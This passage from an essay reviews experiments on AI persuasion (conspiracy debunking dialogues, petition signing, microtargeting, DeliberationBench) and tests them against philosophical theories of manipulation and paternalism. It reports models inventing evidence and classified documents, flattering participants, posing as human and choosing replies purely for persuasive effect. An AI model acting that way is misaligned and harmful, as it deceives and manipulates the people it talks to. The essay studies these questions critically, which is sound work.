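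When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and in Lin and colleagues' study about a third did. The effect of the original debunking dialogues had barely shrunk after two months. This may be because voters continue to hear arguments from the other side, while someone who has learned that evidence for a conspiracy theory was false has little reason to return to it.

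### Changing opinions and getting people to act

Campaigners also want people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 British adults and had models ask them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their names and email addresses on a separate website. Compared with an unrelated chat, the conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

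The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Of eight strategies, giving information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures, though it still increased signing by 16 points. Combining all the strategies, including emotional appeals and asking people to imagine regretting inaction, increased signing by 24 points. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

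The evidence that models persuade with facts therefore applies to opinions, and doesn't show how a model would behave if its operator wanted votes or donations. An operator who cares only about what people do has less reason to rely on evidence. But the differences between strategies were modest, so an operator who prefers to give people information would lose little persuasive effect.

### Tailoring to reasons and tailoring to traits

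In the conspiracy dialogues, the model tailored its arguments to the reasons people gave. A persuader can also tailor a message to traits such as age, party or personality, a practice called *microtargeting*. Researchers call both "personalization," which makes them easy to confuse. But a person can judge whether a reply answers the reason they gave, and may not know why they received a message designed for anxious people.

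There is some evidence that tailoring messages to people's traits works. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz and colleagues found that people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology. But the researchers compared liberal messages with conservative ones, not with a neutral message, so the difference may partly reflect mismatched messages being less persuasive than a neutral one. In the donation experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), messages tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones, while correctly tailored messages beat generic ones in only one of two studies.

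The most widely cited result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), in which Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 personal information about its opponent in a debate. The odds that the opponent would move toward GPT-4's position were 81.2% higher than in debates against humans who had no such information. This figure combines the effect of the information with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4, but *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as the effect of personalization.

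Studies that compare tailored with untailored AI messages usually find much less benefit from tailoring. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found that messages tailored to the recipient were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalization, two of which used demographic and political details. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method added more than a point. These results don't rule out larger gains from tailoring to personality. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), Teeny and Matz argue that demographic tailoring should fail when people don't care about the trait used, and that tailoring to personality or moral values should work better.

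The effect of tailoring to people's reasons is harder to judge. In one of their three methods, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model each participant's own explanation of their opinion, and this also added less than a point. But participants in the comparison group could explain themselves during the conversation, and the model could respond, so the result shows only that knowing people's reasons in advance helps little.

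Comparisons with fixed messages suggest a larger benefit. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written for everyone, and for GPT-4.5 the figure was 52%. But conversations also contain more information, so the benefit may not come from answering people's reasons. To test whether it does, researchers would need to compare these conversations with ones in which the model talks for just as long but ignores what the person says.

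### Deliberation as a standard

If no fact settles a political question, one could instead ask whether a model changes opinions as a fair discussion would. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a test that uses *deliberative polls*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced reading material, and have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree. The organizers then survey the same people again.

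Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, climate, voting and chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models. Three quarters of the participants discussed a set of these proposals, and the rest discussed travel. Unlike in the other experiments, the researchers asked the models to discuss the subject, not to persuade anyone.

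On average, opinions changed in the same direction as in the polls. The relationship was statistically significant for both the questions about American politics and the questions about chatbots, but it did not appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models had similar effects.

However, unlike the polls, the conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. Opinions also became slightly more spread out after the conversations, though this change was not clearly different from that in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear, but they did not test this.

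This standard is strong because people who disagree about taxes can still agree that balanced material and discussion with opponents are a fair way to form an opinion. But the test infers that the process was sound by comparing results, and a model could move average opinion in the same direction as a poll by flattering people or telling them falsehoods. Hewitt and colleagues accept that models may work differently from deliberation, and the lack of depolarization suggests that they do.

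A deliberative poll is also an imperfect standard. Someone has to choose the experts and the reading material. The results go out of date, which is why Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration. A model might give people better information than the poll did, and so move them in a different direction for good reasons.

The result does not extend to models with instructions to persuade. If an operator tells a model which side to argue for, that choice will largely determine whether the model's influence matches the polls. Training a model to match the polls would not solve this, because the model could learn where deliberation usually leads and steer people there. The conclusion would again be settled before the conversation began. Hewitt and colleagues advise against using their test as a training target.

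The test is more useful as a warning. A match with the polls is weak evidence that a model's influence is legitimate, but a large mismatch gives researchers a reason to read the conversations to find out what happened. Hewitt and colleagues would be especially concerned if the mismatch benefited the company that made the model. About half of their proposals concern how chatbots should behave, and those companies have an obvious interest in that question.

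## Are the dialogues manipulative?

A charge of manipulation concerns how a person came to hold an opinion. Comparing a chatbot's influence with a deliberative poll shows only where people's opinions ended up, and lies and flattery can also lead someone to a sensible opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists familiar tactics, such as charming someone, exaggerating the benefits of a choice, nagging, or making a person doubt their own judgment. Philosophers largely agree that such tactics are manipulative, but disagree about what they have in common.

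Most philosophers think manipulation can be justified. If a captured terrorist has hidden a bomb, an interrogator may be right to manipulate her into revealing where it is. So if the debunking dialogues are manipulative, that would count against them, but it wouldn't settle whether anyone should use them.

### Influence that bypasses reason

On one common view, manipulation bypasses a person's ability to reason. The clearest example is subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a message flashes by too quickly to notice and viewers want a Coke without having thought about it. Real subliminal advertising probably doesn't work this way.

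By this standard, the debunking dialogues are not manipulative. Belief in conspiracy theories fell much less when Costello, Pennycook and Rand told the model to persuade people without evidence or arguments. If the dialogues worked by getting around people's reasoning, removing the evidence and arguments should have mattered much less.

But hardly anything is manipulative by this standard. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives. The voters conclude that he is like them, which gives them a reason to support him, so he manipulates them through their own reasoning. Something similar happened to the participant who became 99% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft after a model cited supposedly classified documents. The standard is too narrow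 because it doesn't count that conversation as manipulative.

Defining manipulation as any non-rational influence would be too broad, because dressing well for a job interview would then count as manipulative. A more promising idea is that manipulation makes people's reasoning worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo thinks manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons to make them respond badly.

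Invented documents are clearly manipulative, but the debunking dialogues are harder to judge. Belief fell further when the theory was false than when it was true, which suggests that people responded to the strength of the case. But someone who gives in because a reply contains dozens of claims has reasoned badly, even if every claim is true. Researchers have not separated the participants who weighed the claims from those who were impressed by how many there were.

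### Influence that makes people fall short

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, starts from the idea that beliefs, desires and emotions can each go wrong in their own way. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and a person making a choice should pay attention to what matters for it. On his account, manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these norms. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, gives Othello false beliefs about his wife and a jealousy that nothing she has done justifies.

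Noggle judges manipulation by the manipulator's own view of the norms. Iago is a manipulator because he knows that Othello's suspicion is unfounded, while someone who sincerely passes on a false rumor is only mistaken. Other philosophers apply an objective standard and ask whether the belief is in fact faulty.

The debunking dialogues do well by either standard when the theory is false, because the researchers were trying to bring people's beliefs closer to the truth and almost all of the model's claims were accurate. The bunking conversations do badly because the researchers allowed a model to invent evidence for theories that were mostly false.

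However, a persuader can also use faulty beliefs to lead someone to an accurate conclusion. The debunking model in the bunking experiments was also allowed to invent evidence. If a model invents a document to refute a false theory, the reader gains a more accurate belief about the theory but a false belief about the document. On Noggle's account, deliberately inventing the document would be manipulative even though the reader is better informed overall.

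The same applies to emotions. If the model's praise for one participant's critical thinking was insincere, it was an attempt to make that person feel pride they had not earned. That would be attempted manipulation even if it didn't work. Flattery probably achieved little, since rapport had no clear relation to belief change in the later experiments.

Conspiracy theories that are true present a harder case. The 2024 prompt told the model to argue against whatever theory the participant had named, even if it was true, as with MK-Ultra. If the model had made a strong case that MK-Ultra never happened, that would have been manipulation by the objective standard. It is hard to say whether it would have been manipulation by Noggle's own standard, because the researchers did not know in advance what each person would name, and philosophers dispute whether a language model believes anything.

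In a 2025 book, Noggle extended his account to pressure. He suggests that when nagging or emotional blackmail works, the person makes a different kind of mistake by acting against their own better judgment. Pressure seems to explain little of what happened in the dialogues, because a single message produced most of the effect, and participants lost nothing by continuing to disagree.

Gorin objects that Noggle overlooks manipulation for a person's own good. He imagines a severely depressed patient who can't bring herself to make the decision that fits her considered judgment. Her doctor presents the treatment's success rate in whichever way will lead her to that decision. The patient ends up with no false beliefs and makes a choice she would endorse, but Gorin thinks the doctor has still manipulated her. If he is right, the debunking dialogues could be manipulative even if they left people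 with only accurate beliefs.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, in contrast to persuasion and coercion, which are open. A car dealer who wants her staff to work late could persuade them by pointing out that customers stay out longer on summer evenings, so there are more commissions to earn, or coerce them by threatening to fire them. Either way, the staff would know why they were working late. A manipulator interferes with how people decide without their being aware of it, often by exploiting a weakness.

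One of their examples is an internal Facebook document that leaked in 2017. According to an Australian newspaper, it described how the company could tell when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless," and how advertisers could reach them at those moments. Facebook called the report misleading. A teenager who saw such an advertisement would know it was an advertisement, but not that someone had chosen that moment because the teenager was feeling low.

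Susser and colleagues think manipulation depends more on awareness than on rationality. If your friends parade martinis in front of you when you are trying not to drink, and you knowingly give in, Susser and colleagues don't count that as manipulation, because you made the decision yourself, even if it was a bad one.

Participants in the debunking dialogues could read the AI's arguments and tell from its first reply that it disagreed with them, but they could not see its instruction to change their minds. This seems to have mattered little, since belief fell by about as much when researchers told people beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them. So the dialogues do not appear to depend on hidden influence, although the researchers' warning came with a reassurance that the AI was neutral.

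The dialogues look more manipulative if a hidden intention is enough for manipulation. Radim Belohrad, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks manipulators always present their intentions as different from what they are. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade and then introduced it as neutral, which fits this description even if the introduction had no effect on anyone's beliefs.

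The charge of manipulation is stronger against the experiments that misled participants about who was talking to them. Ballot and colleagues found a larger effect when they presented the model as a human, so the false label may have made it more persuasive. These participants could read every argument, but they were wrong about who wrote it and may have relied on that false belief.

In *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), Klenk argues that manipulation does not have to be hidden. In an example he takes from Anne Barnhill, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes. She may see what he is doing and still cancel the trip out of guilt.

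Klenk adds that if manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the target sees through it. Whether the father is manipulative would then depend on how perceptive his daughter is. Suppose two participants received the same messages from a debunking model, and only one guessed that it had instructions to persuade. It would be strange to conclude that the researchers had done something manipulative only to the other. A defender of the hidden-influence view could reply that the researchers attempted to manipulate both and succeeded with one. But Klenk thinks the people most responsible for manipulation are those who attempt it, and worries that the hidden-influence view makes it too easy to blame users for not noticing.

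### Influence that is careless about reasons

Klenk proposes that a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals to that person any reasons for doing so. One can test this by asking whether the persuader would have used the same method if it had revealed no reasons. For example, a company might send reminders from its meditation app because they help users see why a break would be good for them, or because they keep people using the app. In the second case, the company would send the reminders even if they revealed no reasons to take a break.

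In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk now prefers "indifferent" to "careless," because "careless" misleadingly suggested people who don't plan ahead, while many manipulators are clever schemers. He also does not treat all manipulation as wrong. Parents of small children often choose whatever will work, and he suspects that this is usually fine even though it is manipulative by his definition. He accepts that much of advertising and sales is manipulative too.

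The political experiments contain an unusually clear case of such indifference. In some of their conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues had the chatbot send whichever draft reply a second model predicted would be most persuasive. Because the system selected replies for their effect, this is manipulative on Klenk's account, even when a reply contains an excellent reason.

The 2024 debunking dialogues are less clear. The researchers told the model to persuade "very effectively" and didn't ask for accuracy, which suggests that they put results first. But they also asked it to base its persuasion on people's own reasoning, because they expected good answers to succeed where earlier attempts had failed. Someone who thinks that reasons work, and wants to test this, isn't indifferent to them. The published prompt doesn't show whether the researchers would have been content with a method that worked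 without giving reasons.

On Klenk's account, the version of the dialogue without evidence is the most manipulative of the debunking conversations, because the researchers deliberately chose a method that gave people no reasons. It was also the least effective. The researchers ran it as a comparison, not as a way to change minds, but it shows that a more manipulative conversation isn't necessarily more persuasive.

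### Manipulating with good reasons

Gorin reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He starts from the philosopher Claudia Mills's observation that manipulators care whether a reason will work, not whether it is a good one. Mills concluded that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. But Gorin points out that a good reason is sometimes the most effective one available, and a person who cares only about what works will then use it. He thinks this person is still manipulating.

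In his best example, someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To earn your trust, they spend those months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and facts you can easily check. Then they have to leave the country for good and never tell the lie. Everything they told you was true, and you reasoned well about it. Yet if you later read about the plan in their diary, you could reasonably conclude that they had been manipulating you all along.

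In another example, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming, which won't win her the election. She uses polls to find out which other policies are popular, argues well for them, and wins. Gorin thinks she manipulated the voters, even if those policies were right and people voted for her because of her good arguments.

This seriously challenges the most natural defense of the debunking dialogues, that the evidence was good. The model had a goal but no instruction to be accurate. If it used accurate evidence only because that best served the goal, Gorin would presumably consider the dialogues manipulative even if every claim was true.

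The bunking experiments give some indication of whether the model would have used false claims if they had worked better. When standard GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories, it was about as accurate with permission to invent evidence as it was under instructions to be truthful. When it argued for them, it was much less accurate with that permission. One would expect this pattern from a persuader that tells the truth only when it helps to persuade.

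This evidence comes from GPT-4o under instructions that expressly allowed it to make things up. The 2024 experiments used GPT-4 Turbo, and the prompt did not mention making things up. GPT-5.2, unlike GPT-4o, largely refused to promote conspiracy theories even with that permission. It may have been following a rule about conspiracy theories rather than showing any concern for good reasons, but either way, a model instructed to persuade will not necessarily use whatever works.

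The manipulators in Gorin's examples also hide what they are really after, and he may underrate how much this matters. A defense lawyer might openly tell the jury that her job is to win, and then make only sound arguments because she thinks sound arguments win. Few people would call this manipulation. If it isn't manipulation, then choosing good reasons for their effect is manipulative mainly when the persuader conceals a further purpose. The researchers concealed the instruction to persuade, but they had no plan to exploit the participants' new beliefs. They wanted people to doubt a theory and had the model present reasons to doubt it.

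A more ordinary way to manipulate with good reasons is to leave some out. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna, who is arguing with Bob about abortion and sincerely believes her pro-choice position is right. She withholds some facts about fetal development that Bob would count against it, because she thinks they would mislead him. Breakey calls this *rational manipulation*, in which the persuader gives good reasons for a conclusion they believe but deliberately withholds true information for fear that it will lead the listener to the wrong answer. The listener must also have no compelling reason to expect this. Jurors know that lawyers present one side, so a lawyer who does so is not manipulating them in this sense.

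Paltering means using true statements to mislead, but Anna in Breakey's definition is trying to lead Bob to the truth. The definition is therefore especially relevant to debunking. In a conversation about the Kennedy assassination, a model could mention the congressional committee that suspected a conspiracy and explain what was wrong with its evidence, or it could leave the committee out because mentioning it might strengthen the participant's belief.

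Some features of the dialogues count against the charge of manipulation. Breakey does not think it manipulative to leave out evidence the listener already knows, and participants began by describing the evidence that had convinced them. He also allows persuaders to concentrate on their strongest points when time is short, and says nobody should expect a scientist to bring up pseudoscience. But the researchers had introduced the AI as neutral, so participants had little reason to expect a one-sided case. Whether the dialogues fit Breakey's definition depends on what the model left out and why, but the fact-check covered only what the model said.

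### Who would be the manipulator?

These theories refer to what a persuader intends, believes or cares about, and it is disputed whether a language model does any of these things. If it doesn't, we could say that manipulation requires no intention or that a model cannot manipulate anyone, but neither of these simple answers is very appealing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an algorithm that tries out different notifications and keeps those that increase purchases or votes. It might settle on messages that work by making people feel guilty, although nobody decided to use guilt. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that theories that treat manipulation as trickery apply easily when a person uses an AI system to trick someone, but have trouble when the system develops manipulative methods that nobody intended.

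Human examples suggest that manipulation doesn't require a conscious plan. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and the story suggests that this is their purpose, but Joan doesn't consciously intend it. If Joan is manipulative, a lack of conscious intentions doesn't rule out manipulation by a model. But Joan's needs and resentments explain her behavior, and it is uncertain whether a model has anything comparable.

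Klenk suggests that all influence by machines might be careless, because a machine that can't understand what it is for one thing to be a reason for another can't aim to reveal reasons. But he based this on the limits of earlier systems. The debunking models could identify the reasons behind a person's belief and answer them, and when researchers told a model only to inform people, it explained why their main claims were true or false. This may not be full understanding, but a definition of manipulation that covers anything a chatbot says doesn't help anyone decide how a chatbot should talk to people.

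Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines deception and manipulation by their effects rather than by intention, so a model can deceive or manipulate whether or not it has a mind. On his account, a statement is deceptive if it leads people away from what they would believe under "semi-ideal" conditions, and manipulative if it leads them away from what they would choose. Semi-ideal conditions roughly means having the relevant information and enough time to think. He argues that AI-generated content should be held to stricter standards than people are.

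Since the dialogues were meant to change beliefs, Tarsney's test for deception is more relevant. The dialogues probably pass it when the theory is false. In the first 2024 study, participants' average belief hardly changed in the two months after the dialogue, when they could look things up or talk to friends. This is only a rough substitute for semi-ideal conditions, since nobody knows how many participants looked into the subject again. When a theory is partly true, it is much less clear what a well-informed person would believe, and so whether the dialogue brought people closer to that belief.

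With Tarsney's approach, we can identify a harmful statement without identifying anyone to blame. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers chose the goal, wrote the prompt and knew that participants would not see it. OpenAI's training shaped how the model argued. The model produced the sentences, including the compliments. It would make no sense to blame the prompt, but the prompt is good evidence of what the researchers cared about.

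If the dialogues were manipulative, the people who set the goal would bear most of the responsibility. A sales manager who tells her staff to meet a target, and doesn't ask how, is partly responsible if they lie to customers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron thinks that manipulation can consist of wanting a result and being reckless about how one gets it. That description fits an operator who tells a model to persuade and takes no interest in what it says. It fits the 2024 researchers less well, since they hired a fact-checker, although he could check the model's claims only after it had made them.

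The company that trains a model can be at fault as well as the operator. If it trains the model to flatter people or invent evidence whenever it has a goal, manipulation is likely even when the operator's instructions are innocent. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that developers may intend an AI system's manipulation or simply fail to prevent it.

### The defense

The strongest point in the dialogues' favor is that they gave people relevant evidence and a chance to answer. The participant in the Miami case used that chance to raise new objections. Someone who wants only to control another person's beliefs has no obvious reason to invite objections. But checking the facts behind an argument is harder than answering it, and participants had little time to check them.

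A model told only to inform people reduced belief by about as much as one told to persuade them. If manipulation is defined by what happens to the listener, this suggests that the instruction to persuade did participants little harm. But some theories define manipulation by what the persuader cares about, so the same words can be manipulative from one speaker and not from another. On those theories, the result doesn't show that the original dialogues weren't manipulative. It does show that researchers could drop the goal of persuasion with little apparent loss of effect.

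Even neutral instructions would not satisfy Gorin if an operator chose them only because they persuade just as well. The operator would still be using good reasons merely as a means of changing beliefs. To show they care about more than the effect, operators would have to keep the neutral instructions even if the dialogues stopped moving people's beliefs in the direction the operators wanted.

The philosopher Neil Levy offers a more general defense in *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink* (2019), which argues that many nudges work by giving people reasons. A *nudge* is a change in how someone presents a choice that makes people more likely to pick one option without ruling out the others. For example, patients are more likely to agree to an operation if the surgeon says that 90% of patients survive than if the surgeon says that 10% die. Critics often consider such nudges manipulative because the two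 statements give the same information. Levy argues that a surgeon who chooses to talk about survival is implicitly recommending the operation, and that it is sensible for a patient to take this recommendation into account.

If Levy is right, being influenced in a way that looks non-rational may be a reasonable response to evidence about what the speaker thinks. This would help explain why the dialogues worked better on people who trusted AI. If someone has good reason to think a model is usually accurate, its rejection of a theory is some evidence against the theory. The dialogues would then be even further from manipulation than a nudge, because the reasons are also stated openly.

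But a signal gives people a good reason only if it is reliable. Readers may take a long, confident reply full of facts as a sign that the case is strong. This is often sensible when the speaker is a knowledgeable person, because most people can't talk at length about something that has little evidence behind it. But a language model can write a long and confident case for either side. Participants in Study 1 rated the bunking model as more informative than the debunking one, although it was less accurate, so they were misled by something that normally counts as a reason. Levy's argument therefore supports the view that the dialogues engage people's reasoning, but it does not show that a model has given them good reasons.

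In *An Elusive Concept* (2025), Shlomo Cohen suspects that no definition can capture every kind of manipulation. If he is right, there may be no single correct verdict on the dialogues. It would still be useful to know which features raise suspicion of manipulation and which facts would confirm it. The table applies each theory to the 2024 debunking dialogues.

| Manipulation is influence that... | Are the dialogues manipulative? | Does this depend on facts not yet known? |
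|---|---|---|
| bypasses reason | No | No |
| makes reasoning worse | Probably not, if the theory is false | Yes: whether people weighed the claims or were impressed by their number |
| aims at faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | No, if the theory is false and the means are honest | Yes: how the model argues against true theories |
| is hidden | Mostly not, though the instruction to persuade was hidden | Partly: how many people realized that the AI had this goal |
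| is careless about revealing reasons | Unclear | Yes: whether the researchers would have accepted a method that gave no reasons |
| uses good reasons only because they work | Unclear | Yes: whether GPT-4 Turbo would have used false claims if they had worked better |
| withholds true evidence to prevent a wrong conclusion | Unclear | Yes: what the model left out, and why |

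## Can honest argument still be disrespectful?

A participant could still object to the dialogue even if it turned out that the model was honest and fair and would never have used a false claim. They might say that nobody asked whether they wanted an argument, or that the researchers treated them as a problem to solve.

Philosophers have traditionally seen little to worry about in honest argument. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society should not force adults to do things for their own good, but that others may reason with them and try to persuade them. Someone who hears good reasons can still make up their own mind, so argument is the standard example of influence that respects a person. In *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, Mitchell and Douglas (2024) agree that argument is usually harmless, but they think a persuader can still wrong someone by, for example, interfering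 with their autonomy, treating them as less than an equal, or intervening when it is not the persuader's place. By "wrong" they mean that there is a moral reason against such persuasion, which a stronger reason could outweigh.

### When giving reasons is paternalistic

The best-known argument of this kind is Tsai's *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014). In his main example, Claire has offers from law schools and from PhD programs in philosophy, and about a month to choose. Her father, Peter, doubts that she will consider everything she should, so that same evening he gives her income statistics, job placement data and testimonials about what each profession is like for women. He makes clear that he wants her to choose law, and he isn't open to hearing that he is wrong.

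Everything Peter says may be true and relevant, yet Tsai thinks he has treated Claire paternalistically. Peter acts because he distrusts her ability to gather and weigh evidence for her own good. His intervention conveys this distrust and intrudes on her thinking, so she can't engage with the reasons independently before she decides. Tsai compares this to teaching a philosophical idea, where the teacher should hold back their own opinion at first because students who already know it may never properly consider the idea for themselves.

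*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) agrees with Tsai that Peter acts wrongly, but disagrees about why. It argues that such persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will, while Tsai thinks it is wrong because it undermines the value of their life. If the paper is right, someone who asks a chatbot for the case against their theory is not wronged. On Tsai's account, they might still lose something by not working the question out for themselves.

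In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley (2026) replies that each of these conditions comes in degrees. Every persuader has some distrust, because nobody bothers to persuade someone they expect to reach the right conclusion alone. Galley would find Peter's behavior much less objectionable if Peter had thought only that Claire might have missed a particular article or statistic, offered it tentatively, and been willing to hear her case for philosophy.

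### Distrust, insult and intrusion in the dialogues

In their prompt, the researchers assumed that the participant had reached the wrong conclusion, but one can think someone is wrong without thinking they reason badly. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that most believers had never received good answers to the particular evidence that convinced them. In Galley's terms, they attributed the belief to a rational error rather than a rational incapacity, which he considers the charitable way to interpret someone you disagree with.

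Tsai's condition also concerns the person's own good, which may not have been anyone's main motive. The researchers wanted to test a theory about belief. Someone who uses a chatbot against antisemitic theories may mainly want to protect Jews, and interfering with one person to protect another isn't paternalism in the ordinary sense. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, whose account Galley builds on, defines paternalism more broadly. In her example, a man is asking a question at a talk when a colleague cuts in and makes his point for him because she thinks she can put it better. She cares about the discussion and not about his welfare, but she has still taken over something that was his. By this definition, a dialogue could be paternalistic even if the researchers never considered whether participants would benefit.

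The dialogues conveyed little distrust. In the Miami case, the model began by granting that it was fair to wonder about the police response. Hiding the model's instructions also made the dialogues less insulting, even though it makes them look more manipulative. Claire can tell that Peter doesn't trust her partly because he is open about what he wants, but participants couldn't take offense at an instruction they couldn't see, at least until they found out about it. The warning message that Rabb and colleagues tested was much blunter, and it lowered belief far less than their dialogue did.

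Whether the dialogues intruded on people's thinking depends on their timing. Most participants had reached their view before the survey and began by setting out their own evidence. Mitchell and Douglas think persuasion can come too late as well as too early, and that late persuasion may be even more disrespectful because it implies that the person has already chosen badly. But their example is a woman who has begun to act on her decision about whether to continue a pregnancy. A belief about who shot Kennedy is different because a person can revise it at any time, usually without losing much.

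A belief about a public event also differs from a personal decision. Claire's choice of career depends on what she values, so her father can have all the facts right and still be wrong about what she should do. Whether astronauts landed on the moon doesn't depend on anyone's values. Galley argues that people have authority over their moral judgments much as they do over their own welfare. One could say the same of their judgments about facts, but someone can have the authority to make up their own mind about the moon landing without having authority over whether it happened. This seems to me the main reason Tsai's argument has less force against debunking than against Peter.

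The intrusion is clearest in the experiments that followed the Trump shooting and the murder of Charlie Kirk. Those participants were still forming an opinion, as Claire was, and the model presented its case before much evidence was available. A standard dialogue also contains dozens of claims, much like Peter's pile of statistics. A less intrusive chatbot might ask what the person thinks of a piece of evidence before arguing. The question-asking chatbot that Meyer and colleagues tested came close to this, though it is unclear whether it changed anyone's beliefs.

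### Thinking for oneself

How much an argument can crowd out a person's own thinking depends on what it means to think for oneself. McKenna's *Persuasion and Intellectual Autonomy* starts from Arthur Beckman's work on political marketing. For Beckman, *intellectual autonomy* is the capacity to form opinions without certain kinds of interference, including deception, misinformation, slanted framing and the omission of crucial information. People can take in information and perspectives from others and still think autonomously.

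By this definition, a chatbot doesn't threaten people's autonomy just by arguing with them. It might if it presents only one side, even accurately, because Beckman counts selecting information as a form of interference, and instructions to argue one side encourage a model to select.

McKenna is more tolerant of such methods than Beckman. He considers three ways of persuading people who reject climate science: describing climate change as a technological challenge instead of a reason for regulation, choosing messengers who share the audience's values, and warning people about misleading arguments before they encounter them. He calls these marketing methods because they are meant to sell climate science to a skeptical public. Heavy use of them might stop people from developing the capacity to think for themselves, but he sees no reason to think judicious use would, since interfering with how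 someone thinks about one question needn't damage their ability to think.

A single eight-minute conversation is unlikely to harm anyone's intellectual autonomy. People who took every doubt to a chatbot for years might lose the habit of working things out for themselves, but no experiment has tested this. The dialogues also weaken part of the case for marketing. McKenna turned to marketing because the research available to him suggested that it often works better than evidence and argument. If tailored evidence can persuade many committed believers, there is less need to market the truth to them.

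In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, McKenna (2025) argues that a method of persuasion can change someone's mind rationally and still be wrong to use. So even proof that participants weighed the tailored evidence well wouldn't show that the researchers treated them well.

The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defends outright interference in his 2013 book *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence*. He argues that people are biased and overconfident, so they tend to think that advice about avoiding bias is meant for somebody else. Since they can't be relied on to correct themselves, he thinks others may sometimes interfere without asking. He allows this only if there is good evidence that it will leave the people it affects epistemically better off, and if moral and other practical reasons don't count against it.

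A debunking dialogue may not interfere with anyone's inquiry, since it gives people more to consider and leaves them free to look elsewhere. If it does interfere, it probably meets the first requirement when the theory is false, but doesn't clearly meet it when the theory is partly true. Whether it meets the second requirement depends partly on whether it is disrespectful, since disrespect is one of the moral reasons that could count against it. Ahlstrom-Vij's argument can show that better beliefs are worth some interference, but not that a particular way of producing them is respectful.

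### Reasoning with people and managing them

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson distinguished two attitudes we can take toward other people. With the *participant attitude*, we see someone as a person we can argue with, thank or resent. With the *objective attitude*, we see what someone says and does as the effect of causes, and ask how to manage, treat or avoid that person. He thought the objective attitude was sometimes appropriate, for example toward a person with severe delusions. But he thought that anyone who takes a wholly objective attitude toward another person can only pretend to reason with them.

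Galley borrows an example from the philosopher Mark Schroeder, whose wife compliments him on a jasmine vine he has been growing. He wonders whether she really likes it or is just in a good mood because she found a coin in a vending machine. If he explains her compliment by her mood, he stops treating it as an opinion. Psychologists risk doing the same to believers when they explain belief in a conspiracy theory only by the comfort it provides, without asking whether the believer has reasons.

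In the debunking dialogues, the model answered people's reasons, as a good opponent would, while the researchers administered the conversation as a treatment and measured its effect. Studying a conversation this way isn't disrespectful in itself, since researchers also measure the effects of lessons. It is more troubling that participants' reasons could change the model's next reply but not its goal of reducing their belief.

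Galley thinks this closedness is much of what is wrong with Peter's behavior. People who respect each other as reasoners offer reasons and are open to learning from each other, but Peter won't listen to Claire. Someone who argues in good faith risks losing the argument and having to think again, but someone who uses a model to argue for a fixed conclusion does not.

Language models can depart from a conclusion they are told to argue for. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to promote conspiracy theories truthfully, it sometimes argued against the theories instead. GPT-4 Turbo might likewise have conceded that a true theory was true. But such a concession would have had little effect beyond the conversation, because the model did not learn from what participants wrote. The researchers could have learned from the transcripts, but only after the participant had left.

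This one-sidedness is the best reason to call the dialogues disrespectful. Researchers could easily reduce it by telling the model only to inform people, which seems to preserve most of the effect.

### What participants made of it

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) analyzed the 2024 transcripts using statistical modeling and close reading. They report in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that resistance played a central role among the participants most invested in their theory. Some people who weren't convinced just said so, but others were angry. "I can't argue with a computer," one wrote, and another was "sick of talking to a pile of wires" and told the model to take a hike.

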